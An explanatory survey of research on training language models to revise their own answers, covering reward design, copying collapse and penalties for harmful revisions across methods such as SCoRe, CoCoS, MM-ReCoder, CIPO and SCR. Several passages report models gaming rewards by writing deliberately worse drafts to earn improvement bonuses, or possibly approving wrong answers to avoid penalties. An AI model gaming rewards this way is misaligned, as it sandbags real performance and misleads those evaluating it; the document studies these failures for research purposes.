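After extended Pair-SFT, the model's revisions corrected none of its wrong drafts and made none of its correct drafts wrong. It may still have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, which the table doesn't count, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as overly biased against changing its answer. It learned this bias only from imitating correct answers, without any negative examples.

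The zeros may exaggerate the change a little. Kumar and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so a model that is only somewhat more likely to keep its draft than change it can keep it every time.

Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, also compared training with and without correct-to-correct examples. In one setting, adding them lowered the best accuracy of Phi-3-mini's revised answers from 39.4% to 35.6%. But the 35.6% figure varied by about 7 points between runs, and they measured accuracy, not how much the model changed its answers.

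### What the edit distances showed

Kumar and colleagues also compared the models' edit-distance ratios, which divide the edit distance between two answers by their combined length. Identical answers have a ratio of 0. If each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, two 1,000-character answers have a ratio of at most 0.5, and 50 edits give a ratio of 0.025.

The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its draft. The models trained with STaR and Pair-SFT changed much less and often made no edits. The Pair-SFT model was somewhat more likely to edit than the STaR model.

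Small edits can still make a correct answer wrong, since a model can copy nearly all of a solution and change only the final number. Under plain STaR, edits were mostly smaller than the untrained model's, but revision changed whether the answer was correct on 25.0% of problems, compared with 20.4% for the untrained model.

Another problem with supervised training was that the models practised on old mistakes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of drafts written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new drafts.

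### Reinforcement learning on the second answer

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practises on its own current drafts. Kumar and colleagues tried an ordinary version that rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, using REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Like GRPO, REINFORCE usually compares each attempt's reward with an average, and when it does, a wrong revision counts as a negative example.

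Both answers became more accurate during training, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model quickly learned to leave its answer unchanged much of the time.

So behaviour collapse can happen with or without penalties for failed revisions. Penalties might still make it faster or more severe, but comparing these two experiments can't show whether they do, because the experiments differ in too many other ways, including where the drafts came from.

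### Why keeping the draft pays

Suppose one model gets 50% of its drafts right and reaches 60% by revising, while another gets 60% of its drafts right and copies them unchanged. Both earn the same reward for their second answers, so that reward doesn't favour learning to correct. If drafts also earn a reward, the copying model earns more in total.

Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where researchers train a model on many tasks, hoping it will learn how to learn from examples. If the model can memorise the tasks instead, it may ignore the examples. Similarly, if a model can learn to answer the training problems directly, training puts little pressure on it to learn how to use a draft. Both approaches can earn the same training reward, but only real correction would carry over to new problems.

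There is also a more immediate reason to stop revising. On the test problems, the untrained Gemini model scored 41.4% after revising its drafts and would have scored 52.6% by repeating them, so repeating them was the better policy at that stage. But a model that rarely revises gives training few good revisions to reward. It then doesn't get the practice that would make revising worthwhile, and it can become reluctant to revise in general.

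This explanation predicts less copying when copying can't succeed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models under this condition in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*. They gave the model up to five turns, told it to try again only after a wrong answer, and stopped once it was right, so repeating a draft earned nothing. They also penalized repeated answers and gave smaller rewards for answers that took more turns. Over training, the share of answers that weren't repeats rose from 80% to more than 90%, even though wrong revisions still earned no reward. The repetition penalty probably explains part of the rise, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

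### Repetition without any practice at revising

Models can also start repeating themselves after training that contains no revisions. Liu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on first answers alone. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row. They found a similar pattern in publicly available models. After reinforcement learning, the share of distinct answers over several turns fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion.

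They explain this by the way training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model ignores its earlier attempts and gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, the chance that two attempts agree is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of its answers. A model with ten equally likely answers repeats itself 10% of the time. If one answer has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, that rises to 81%.

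Supervised training can have the same effect. *MM-ReCoder* reports that before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its code on 10.9% of second attempts at reproducing a chart. After training on 160,000 charts with the correct code and no second attempts, it repeated its code 81.5% of the time. Neither this training nor Liu and colleagues' single-turn training included failed revisions, but a developer who saw only the finished model could easily blame the repetition on negative examples of failed revisions.

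### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, to make copying less attractive. In Stage I, they reward the second answer but hold the first close to what the original model would have written:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\big]$$

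Here $x_1$ is the problem, $y_2$ is the revision and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term penalises any change in how the model drafts, so the model gains little reward by writing a better draft and copying it. Copying leaves its score near the original draft accuracy, so it has to learn to revise to score higher.

In Stage II, training rewards both answers, and the revision also gets a progress bonus of $\alpha\,[r(y_2)-r(y_1)]$. Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10. The model can now improve its first drafts, but it begins this stage having already learned to make useful changes.

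### What the progress bonus changes

It would be natural to assume that so large a bonus makes a model more willing to revise. For a given draft, it doesn't change which choice is better on average. If the draft scores $r_1$ and the revision scores $r_2$, the second answer earns

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2-r_1)$$

Repeating the draft earns $r_1$, because there is no progress. The difference between revising and repeating is therefore

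$$(1+\alpha)(r_2-r_1)$$

The bonus multiplies whatever revising would have gained or lost by $1+\alpha$, and revising still pays exactly when the revision is better on average than the draft. With an $\alpha$ of 10, the stakes are 11 times as high:

| | No bonus | Bonus with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a correct draft | 1 | 1 |
| Spoil a correct draft | 0 | −10 |
| Leave a wrong draft wrong | 0 | 0 |
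| Repair a wrong draft | 1 | 11 |

Suppose a model estimates that a draft has a 70% chance of being correct, and that revision would spoil a correct draft 10% of the time and repair a wrong one 20% of the time. Revising then changes the expected reward by $0.3\times0.2-0.7\times0.1=-0.01$ without the bonus and $-0.11$ with it. In both cases, revising would increase the expected reward only if the chance of repairing a wrong draft were above 23.3%. To change that threshold, a developer would have to weight spoiled and repaired drafts differently.

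The bonus gives the reward for revising well more weight relative to the reward for drafting well and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But if revision still does more harm than good and the model can't tell which drafts to leave alone, the bonus only pushes it harder towards copying its drafts. That may be why it helps to have Stage I first.

The comparison is different when drafts can change. In the earlier example without the bonus, the model that improves its drafts from 50% to 60% earns an average total of 1.1 for its two answers, and the copying model earns 1.2. The bonus raises the first model's total to 2.1 and leaves the copying model's at 1.2. A model could earn even more by writing wrong drafts on purpose and then correcting them.

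Kumar and colleagues limit this incentive by rewarding the draft only for its own score (a discount factor of 0). When they also gave drafts credit for 80% of the later reward and reduced $\alpha$ to 1, the model went back to copying.

### What SCoRe achieved

On MATH, SCoRe raised draft accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0% and accuracy after revision from 41.4% to 64.4%. The share of all problems where the model changed a correct draft to a wrong answer fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share of wrong drafts that it corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

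These percentages have different denominators, which makes the two improvements look more similar than they were. Out of 500 problems, harmful flips fell from 79 to 7, while recoveries rose from 23 to 29. The net effect of revising improved by 15.6 percentage points, with 14.4 from fewer harmful flips and only 1.2 from more recoveries, so the model had mostly learned when not to change its answer.

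This still looks more like selective caution than a general reluctance to make changes, because the recovery rate also rose. The drafts still wrong after training were probably harder on average, so the rise may understate how much the model improved at correction.

The results on code are better evidence that the model learned to repair mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. Draft accuracy hardly changed, from 53.7% before training to 52.4% after, so the wrong drafts were probably about equally hard to fix. The model corrected 32% of its wrong drafts, up from 17% (15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9%). It turned a correct draft into a wrong one on 3.0% of problems, down from 4.9%.

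When revising, the model sometimes rewrote the whole solution and sometimes kept the correct parts and changed the rest. It often showed more steps in its calculations the second time, perhaps because this made a correct answer more likely.

Their ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, suggest that both stages helped. These are the results on MATH:

| Version | Draft correct | Revision correct | Change |
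|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on first answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Removing the bonus lowered final accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, so it is uncertain how much the bonus contributed. Even without the bonus, the model gained from revising.

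### Small models that barely edit to begin with

A developer can mistake a model that never edited much for one that collapsed during training. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with Gemini 1.5 Flash before any correction training. When the second answer was wrong, Qwen had made minimal changes (an edit-distance ratio of at most 0.05) in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. On MBPP, revision changed only 1.4% of Qwen's answers from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong.

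Having the draft in the prompt may itself encourage repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures how the probability of a failed action changes once the prompt contains a record of the action and its failure. The record gives the model both text to copy and a reason not to copy it, and if the first effect is stronger, the failed action becomes more likely. In a follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), recording a failed move made it more likely if the model would never have chosen it, but somewhat less likely if it was a mistake the model was already likely to make. In the SCoRe setting, though, the prompt includes the draft but not whether it failed, so there is less to counteract copying.

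Stage I of SCoRe failed on the small Qwen model. The drafts and revisions were so similar that training couldn't change one without changing the other. Rewarding better revisions therefore also moved the drafts away from their original form, the penalty for that change grew uncontrollably, and the reward fell to zero.

To test this explanation, Cho, Kang and colleagues first taught a copy of the model to give second answers that differed from its first. Stage I then ran without collapsing, even with a strong penalty on draft changes. Removing that penalty also prevented the collapse.

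Their own method, CoCoS, uses a single reward for both answers:

$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of unit tests that the draft and revision pass, so a program can earn partial credit for passing some of the tests. With $\gamma$ at 0, the model learned to write bad drafts to leave room for improvement. With $\gamma$ at 1, only the revision counted, and the model failed to learn self-correction. Cho, Kang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

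At that setting, a correct draft followed by a correct revision earns 0.5, while a failed draft followed by a correct revision earns 1. The incentive to write bad drafts is therefore weaker but still there. Qwen didn't seem to exploit it much. After CoCoS training, its draft accuracy on MBPP was 45.0%, close to the 46.4% it reached in a comparison run that optimised only the second answer.

Revision then raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2%. The model corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.8%. When training optimised only the second answer, the model spoiled just as many right answers but corrected wrong ones on only 4.0% of problems. Both versions learned from above- and below-average attempts, so using failures as negative examples didn't by itself determine how many wrong answers the models corrected.

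Partial credit also helped on MBPP, where right-or-wrong scoring gave a final accuracy of 51.2%. On HumanEval, it also raised final accuracy, but the revisions fixed a smaller share of failed tests (4.7% instead of 9.6%). These results don't show that large edits became common, because they measure correctness and a model can fix a program by changing one function name, as CoCoS did in one case.

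### Revising only after finding an error

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) changed the procedure so that the model judges its own draft and revises it only if it decides the draft is wrong. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgements separately.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, the trained model recognised 91.2% of correct drafts as correct and 65.8% of wrong drafts as wrong. Since 62.2% of its drafts were correct, about 82% of the drafts it chose to revise must have been wrong. Copying the draft unchanged would therefore have given a correct answer in only about 18% of these cases, compared with 62% if the model had revised every draft. However, the model left about a third of wrong drafts unrevised.

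Under ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning, the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply. It fell less under SCoRe, and PAG prevented the sharp fall. When Jiang and colleagues made PAG revise every draft, not just those it judged wrong, the share fell rapidly. PAG has an advantage on this measure because it mostly revises wrong drafts, which ought to change more often. Still, the drop when it revised every draft is good evidence that choosing when to revise makes a difference.

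The improvements in accuracy were smaller:

| Draft and final accuracy | PAG | SCoRe | Ordinary multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.2%, 65.2% | 61.9%, 63.9% | 62.1%, 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.1%, 36.7% | 32.0%, 35.2% | 33.3%, 35.4% |

PAG had the best final accuracy for both models, but for Llama its advantage came from better drafts, since PAG gained less from revision than the other methods did. Ordinary training still improved accuracy through revision even though the model changed its answers less and less, so fewer changes don't necessarily mean that the useful ones have gone.

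SCoRe did no better than ordinary training in this test. That doesn't refute the original result, because Jiang and colleagues used much smaller models than Gemini and had to write their own version of SCoRe, since the original code wasn't public. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe gained 2.6 points from revision across four benchmarks, compared with 1.1 for ordinary training.

Adding a progress bonus to PAG also did not help on its own. Final accuracy was 64.7% without the bonus and 64.4% with it, but rose to 65.2% when Jiang and colleagues also normalised the training signals for answers and judgements separately. They think normalising the two together had weakened the bonus. Normalisation divides the signals by their spread, so it can cancel much of the increase in their size that the bonus provides.

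### Several revisions of the same draft

*MM-ReCoder* changes which revisions are compared with each other during training. In ordinary multi-turn GRPO, the model revises a different draft in each attempt within a group. One attempt might copy a draft that scores 0.9, while another improves a draft from 0.5 to 0.7. If the group's average final score is 0.8, training reinforces the copy and penalises the improvement. These errors should roughly average out over many groups, but they make it harder for the model to learn which revisions help.

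If all members of the group revise the same draft, their rewards differ only because of their revisions. In the second example, copying the draft would score 0.5, and the revision that scored 0.7 would get the credit. *MM-ReCoder* first trains the model this way, then returns to separate drafts to improve its overall coding. Unlike SCoRe, it shows the model the chart its code produced, or the error message if the code failed.

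These are the results of training with rule-based scores on ChartMimic, a benchmark of charts to reproduce:

| Training | Repeated code | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafts | 46.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 83.9 |
| Shared drafts, with half the data single-turn | 63.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 83.4 |
| Shared drafts | 16.8% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 82.6 |
| Shared drafts, then separate drafts | 21.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 86.0 |

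All four versions use GRPO and its penalties, yet their repetition rates range from 16.8% to 63.0%. Adding training on single answers was enough to bring back most of the repetition. The shared-draft model made changes more often, but it also made more charts worse.

The paper attributes copying to the fact that, before reinforcement learning, changing a working draft made it worse on average. That was probably a factor, but it was just as true of shared drafts, where there was much less copying. With shared drafts, the cleaner comparison between revisions may have helped the model find useful changes before it stopped making any.

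Another version used separate drafts and paid a fixed bonus for any improvement. Repetition fell to 0.3%, and 87.5% of charts improved. But the model had learned to write worse drafts, whose average score dropped from 81.8 to 66.7. A developer who looked only at the size and success of the revisions would have thought this was the best method.

Even without this kind of cheating, a model that rarely repeats its code may still make few substantial changes. The final *MM-ReCoder* model, which was also trained on scores from an AI judge, repeated its code only 2.2% of the time. Among charts that rendered correctly both times, its rule-based score rose on only 7.3% and fell on 4.5%, so most of the changes made no difference to that score.

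### Training that made models revise more

Reinforcement learning can also increase how often a model revises. *ReForm* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to translate mathematical statements into a formal language and refine its translations over several rounds. After supervised training, 86.3% of its outputs stopped after one round. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 70.6%, and the share with two rounds rose from 12.0% to 25.7%. A few outputs had four or five rounds, although the supervised examples had at most three.

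Imitation can have the same effect when the examples show enough correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model detects that its answer has gone wrong and tries again after researchers disturb its internal activity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets in which between 10% and 90% of the examples showed self-correction. The model tried again more often when trained on more of these examples, but the share of attempts that improved its answer stayed flat.

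Practice at revising can also help models correct their answers successfully. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains a model both to generate answers and to revise them. Without the revision training, the model's correction rate fell from 15.0% to 7.2%.

### The missing comparison

No published study of self-correction in language models appears to have tested whether using failed revisions as negative examples, with everything else held fixed, changes how often or how much a model revises. Research on grammar correction or program repair may contain such a comparison under another name.

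SCoRe's ablation with STaR comes fairly close to testing whether penalising failed revisions makes models reluctant to change their answers. STaR learns only from successes, and using it in Stage II halved the gain from revision, from 4.4 points to 2.2. If failed revisions were the main cause of reluctance, we might expect leaving them out to help. But using STaR also replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, and the ablation reports accuracy but not edit sizes. *MM-ReCoder* measures repetition, but it changes how the model practises revising and keeps the penalties throughout.

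To test this directly, researchers could train two identical copies of a model on revisions of their own drafts. One copy would learn from successes and failures. For the other, the researchers would set the negative advantages on revisions to zero, much as Setlur and colleagues did for single answers, and leave the training of drafts unchanged. Both copies would then revise the same fixed set of drafts, so that differences in drafting couldn't affect the comparison. At each level of difficulty, the researchers would measure how often each copy changed the answer, how large its edits were and how often it corrected a wrong answer.

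## Can penalties for harmful revisions teach a model when to revise?

Some developers try to make revision safer by adding a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this penalty, a draft has to seem more likely to be wrong before revising it is worth the risk. Whether the model learns to revise selectively or just revises less often depends largely on how well it can judge its own drafts.

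### When revising pays

Suppose a draft is right with probability $q$. Revision repairs a wrong draft with probability $f$ and breaks a right one with probability $h$. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a harmful flip costs an extra $\lambda$. Compared with keeping the draft, revising changes the expected reward by

$$(1-q)f - q\,h\,(1+\lambda)$$

This is positive when

$$q < \frac{f}{f + h(1+\lambda)}$$

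In Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of reading comprehension questions, $f$ was 0.35 and $h$ was 0.054. The threshold is therefore about 0.87 with no penalty and 0.76 when $\lambda$ is 1.

If this model couldn't tell its right drafts from its wrong ones at all, $q$ would be 0.893 for every draft. That is above both thresholds, so the model would do best never to revise. If it could always recognise a wrong draft, it would revise only those, and the penalty would make no difference.

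Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose the model can flag some of its drafts as doubtful, and that $f$ and $h$ are the same for flagged drafts as for the rest:

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 40% (140 of 349) | 60% (209 of 349) |
| Right drafts flagged | 20% (584 of 2,921) | 15% (438 of 2,921) |
| Chance that a flagged draft is right | 0.81 | 0.68 |
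| Recoveries and harmful flips if it revises them | 49 and 32 | 73 and 24 |
| Worth revising with no penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Worth revising with λ = 1 | No | Yes |

With the weak signal, revising the flagged drafts would add 17 right answers. At a $\lambda$ of 1, the penalty outweighs that gain, so the model does best by never revising. With the strong signal, the same penalty doesn't change the model's behaviour. A penalty can therefore make a moderately selective model reluctant to revise at all.

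How strong a penalty has to be to do this varies a great deal between tasks. A model with no signal at all should revise everything as long as its recoveries outnumber its harmful flips by more than $1+\lambda$ to one. On BoolQ, Olmo-3.1-32B made 96 recoveries and 40 flips, so it should still revise at a $\lambda$ of 1 but not at 2. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B made 381 recoveries and 44 flips, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 7.6 to stop it. (SCoRe's progress bonus doesn't move the threshold at all, because it magnifies recoveries and harmful flips equally.)

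Hard corrections have a lower threshold even without the penalty. If $f$ is only 0.05 and $h$ is still 0.054, a $\lambda$ of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.48 to 0.32. A model that gave its draft a 40% chance of being right would attempt the correction without the penalty but not with it. But if the model is sure that the draft is wrong, $q$ is 0 and revising is worthwhile at any $\lambda$, even if success is unlikely.

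### Can models tell which drafts to revise?

Zhang tested 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every draft lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The losses on BoolQ are unsurprising, since most models got over 80% of their drafts right.

Some gains elsewhere were very large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19.1% of its correct drafts wrong. But its first drafts were unusually poor overall. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.6% on the same test for a Llama model about an eighth the size when it worked through each problem step by step. The gain may not carry over to better drafts.

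Rewording the instruction is the simplest way to change a model's willingness to revise. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ drafts. The neutral one asked for a quick check and told the model not to change its answer unless the passage contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful flips than recoveries.

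*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also reports a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones when researchers vary the prompt or the examples in it. We would expect this from the threshold if an instruction mainly changed how readily a model revises and did little to help it identify wrong drafts.

Zhang also trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to request a revision at all. A gate sees only the draft and some measurements of it, such as the model's confidence in its answer, the probabilities of its tokens and whether the answer is in the right format. These are some of the accuracies:

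| Model and task | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, perfect selection of which drafts to revise would have added 3.7 points. The gate added 1.4, so the drafts contained some usable information for making that choice. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2.

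On Corr2Cause, the gates sometimes blocked far too many revisions. The DeepSeek model's gate let through 138 of 301 recoveries and 33 of 50 harmful flips, so it blocked 163 recoveries to avoid 17 flips. These counts come from separate summaries, but they agree with the accuracies. The gate for Qwen3-Coder gained nothing, while revising every draft would have gained 27.6 points.

A gate can fail like this even if it is good at spotting wrong drafts, because it also has to predict whether a revision would fix them. Zhang points out that an uncertain draft may still be wrong after a second attempt. Zhang also describes the gate results as exploratory, since the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions that weren't used to tune it. A gate is a separate program, so a good one shows that the draft contains a signal, but not that the model would learn to use it under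 a penalty.

### Practising on right and wrong attempts

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra penalty for harmful flips to training. Its method is called correction-oriented policy optimization, or CIPO. At each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems and learns from them through ordinary GRPO. CIPO then builds new prompts from some of the model's recent attempts. Each prompt contains the problem, one attempt presented as a candidate solution of unknown correctness, and a request for the model's own solution. The model writes eight solutions to each prompt and learns from these as well.

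The candidates include both failed and successful attempts, so the model has to determine whether each one is right. A new solution earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a further penalty of $\lambda = 1$ if it is wrong and the candidate was right. Failing to repair a wrong candidate brings no extra penalty.

CIPO also controls the share of right candidates, which starts at 30% and can range from 20% to 80%. If the average reward after right candidates drops below 0.8, CIPO raises their share. It also gives priority to problems the model gets right in three to six out of eight attempts.

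Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and measured the accuracy of its ordinary answers on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.82% |
| GRPO | 59.83% |
| GRPO with 16 attempts per problem | 61.10% |
| CIPO | 64.38% |
| CIPO without the penalty | 57.41% |
| CIPO with an equal mix of right and wrong candidates | 60.19% |
| CIPO with candidates only from the start of training | 60.47% |
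| CIPO without the priority for medium-difficulty problems | 60.98% |

Removing the penalty lowered the score by 7 points, more than any other change, and left the model worse than plain GRPO. Ren and colleagues conclude that the penalty stops the model from correcting too much and losing abilities it already had. They give only one result for each version, so chance could explain some of the drop, but 7 points is a large difference.

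The published formulas do not clearly explain how the penalty could have had this effect. All eight solutions in a group follow the same candidate, and GRPO divides their advantages by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the candidate is right and six of the eight new solutions are right. Right and wrong solutions get rewards of 1 and 0 without the penalty, and 1 and −1 with it. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 in both cases, because the penalty doubles both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation.

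The penalty can still affect training by changing the mix of right and wrong candidates. If 85% of the solutions after right candidates are right, their average reward is 0.85 without the penalty and 0.70 with it. Because the target is 0.8, CIPO would show the model fewer right candidates without the penalty and more with it. If the code follows the formulas, the model may have learned restraint from this extra practice with right candidates, with no direct contribution from the larger punishment for each flip. The penalty would count in full in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread.

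CIPO improved correction. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests how well models judge and correct given solutions, the correction score rose from 67.64% to 75.38%. Ordinary training with GRPO achieved about 40% of that gain, raising the score to 70.71%. The CIPO model trained only on mathematics problems, but its correction score on symbolic problems also rose, from 86.69% to 92.72%. On commonsense questions, the score fell slightly, from 49.07% to 48.72%. An 8-billion-parameter code model improved from 60.79% to 64.99% at repairing faulty programs, compared with 62.46% under GRPO.

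If CIPO mainly taught the model when to revise, the model should also have become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, it scored 94.00% at judging solutions after CIPO, barely higher than the 93.87% after GRPO. But it already scored 92.82% before training, so there was little room to improve.

Ren and colleagues don't report how often the model changed a candidate's answer, how many harmful flips it made or how its recovery rate varied with difficulty. They tested only the full method on CriticBench, so we don't know whether removing the penalty would have made correction worse. One result suggests that CIPO didn't narrow the model's range. Its average pass@32 on three competition benchmarks was 85.56%, against 78.33% for GRPO. This measures ordinary attempts rather than revisions, but a model that had become more cautious in general would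 be less likely to score this high.

### When a failed repair scores below not trying

Penalising a model for changing right answers to wrong ones doesn't discourage it from trying and failing to correct wrong answers. Structured Reasoning (SCR), by Han and colleagues, penalises those failed corrections as well. They wanted to reduce wasted effort after finding that over 90% of the revisions in four models' long reasoning either confirmed a right answer or left a wrong one wrong.

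In SCR, a model writes an answer, then a critique that ends in T (correct) or F (incorrect). It stops after a T and writes a revision after an F. Reinforcement learning has two stages. Stage I rewards correct first answers and accurate critiques, and leaves revisions out of the update. Stage II rewards correct final answers and adds a penalty for each revision: −0.1 for fixing an incorrect answer, −0.3 for leaving it incorrect, and −0.5 for revising a correct answer, even if it stays correct. Not revising scores 0.

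Combining this score with the point for a right final answer gives the following rewards:

| | Stop after the draft | Revise and end up right | Revise and end up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Draft right | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the draft is certainly wrong and the chance of repairing it is $f$, revising earns

$$0.9f - 0.3(1-f) = 1.2f - 0.3$$

on average. This is above zero only when $f$ is more than 0.25. A correction that works one time in five would be well worth attempting if accuracy were all that counted, since a wrong draft has nothing to lose. Under SCR's reward, it is a mistake.

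Doubt about the draft raises the bar much further, because revising a right draft costs 0.5 even when it does no damage. Revising then pays when

$$q < \frac{1.2f - 0.3}{1.2f + 0.2 + h}$$

With the BoolQ values of $f$ and $h$, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.18, so the model would have to be more than 82% sure that its draft was wrong before revising. Some of this strictness is deliberate, since a needless revision uses computation. But a threshold this low would discourage many revisions that raise accuracy on average.

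A format rule adds to the problem. The model earns its format reward only if a revision follows every F, so it loses that reward if it marks an answer wrong and stops there. When it is unlikely to fix a wrong draft, it can expect the highest reward from marking the draft right. Stage II no longer rewards accurate critiques, but its updates still change how the model critiques. The reward could therefore teach the model to approve wrong answers to hard problems.

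Suppose eight attempts at a hard problem all end in a wrong answer. In four, the model judged its draft correct and stopped. In the other four, it recognised the error, tried to fix it and failed. Under a simple right-or-wrong reward, all eight score 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Under SCR's reward, the attempts that stopped score 0.3 more than those that tried a correction. The advantage is therefore +1 for stopping and −1 for trying, and training makes stopping more likely. Among these methods, this is the clearest way that failed corrections can make a model reluctant to revise on hard problems.

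It is unknown whether this happened in practice, because Han and colleagues give figures for the model's critiques after Stage I but not at the end of Stage II, when any drift towards false approval would show up. After Stage I, Qwen2.5-7B's critiques were right 87.1% of the time on average across the mathematics benchmarks, up from 56.3%. Before training, the model approved 93.0% of its correct drafts, but only 40.9% of the drafts it approved were correct. After Stage I, 75.3% of the approved drafts were correct, but the model rejected about a quarter of its correct drafts.

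Stage II did improve final accuracy:

| Average over eight benchmarks | GRPO | SCR after Stage I | SCR after Stage II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.60% | 43.92% | 48.03% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.03% | 34.72% | 39.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.63% | 33.45% | 34.25% |

Qwen2.5-7B also improved on hard problems during Stage II, rising from 9.00% to 13.67% on AIME 2025 and from 44.46% to 50.12% on AMC, another set of competition problems. Llama's AMC score fell from 26.51% to 24.46%. Qwen's gains would be less likely if it had widely given up on difficult questions. But Stage II also trains the first answers, and the results don't show how much of the gain came from better drafts and how much from better revisions.

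Han and colleagues also tested three settings of the reward weights on Qwen2.5-3B. With the original weights, revising a wrong draft is justified only if the chance of success is above 0.25. Doubling the weight of the revision score raises this threshold to 0.43, and doubling the weight of final accuracy lowers it to 0.14. Average accuracy on mathematics was 29.71% with the lowest threshold, 30.96% with the original and 29.86% with the highest, so a threefold increase from lowest to highest had little effect. Either the model didn't respond much to the threshold, or it gave up too few corrections to change accuracy much.

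A developer can discourage careless revision without penalizing failed repairs. *ManimCode* (2026) trains a model to revise programs that produce educational animations. A revision that fails to render scores −1 if the draft rendered and 0 if it didn't. Near-copies of the draft also score 0, so the model earns no reward for changing only a word or two.

### Training the decision itself

In the methods so far, a model infers when to revise from what happens afterwards. In ReVISE, Lee, Oh and colleagues instead train this choice directly. The model writes an answer and then produces either a token that ends the text or one that starts a refinement. It learns which to produce from preference pairs. After a right answer, stopping is the chosen response and refining is the rejected one, and after a wrong answer these labels are swapped.

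ReVISE trains a model in two stages. The pairs in the first stage differ only in the final token, so they teach just the decision to stop or refine. In the second stage, stopping after a wrong answer is still the rejected response, but the chosen response is the refinement marker followed by a correct worked solution from the dataset, which also teaches the model how to refine. Failed revisions never appear as negative examples, so ReVISE can't teach a model to avoid kinds of correction that often fail.

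However, these pairs teach the model whether a draft is wrong, which is not quite the same as whether revising would help. If right and wrong drafts appear in training as often as the model writes them, and the two tokens start out equally likely, the DPO formula favours revising whenever $q$ is below one half. That threshold is correct only if $f$ equals $h$. With Llama-3.1-70B's values on BoolQ, the model would skip useful revisions whenever $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.87. On problems where revision breaks right drafts more often than it repairs wrong ones, the model would revise too often.

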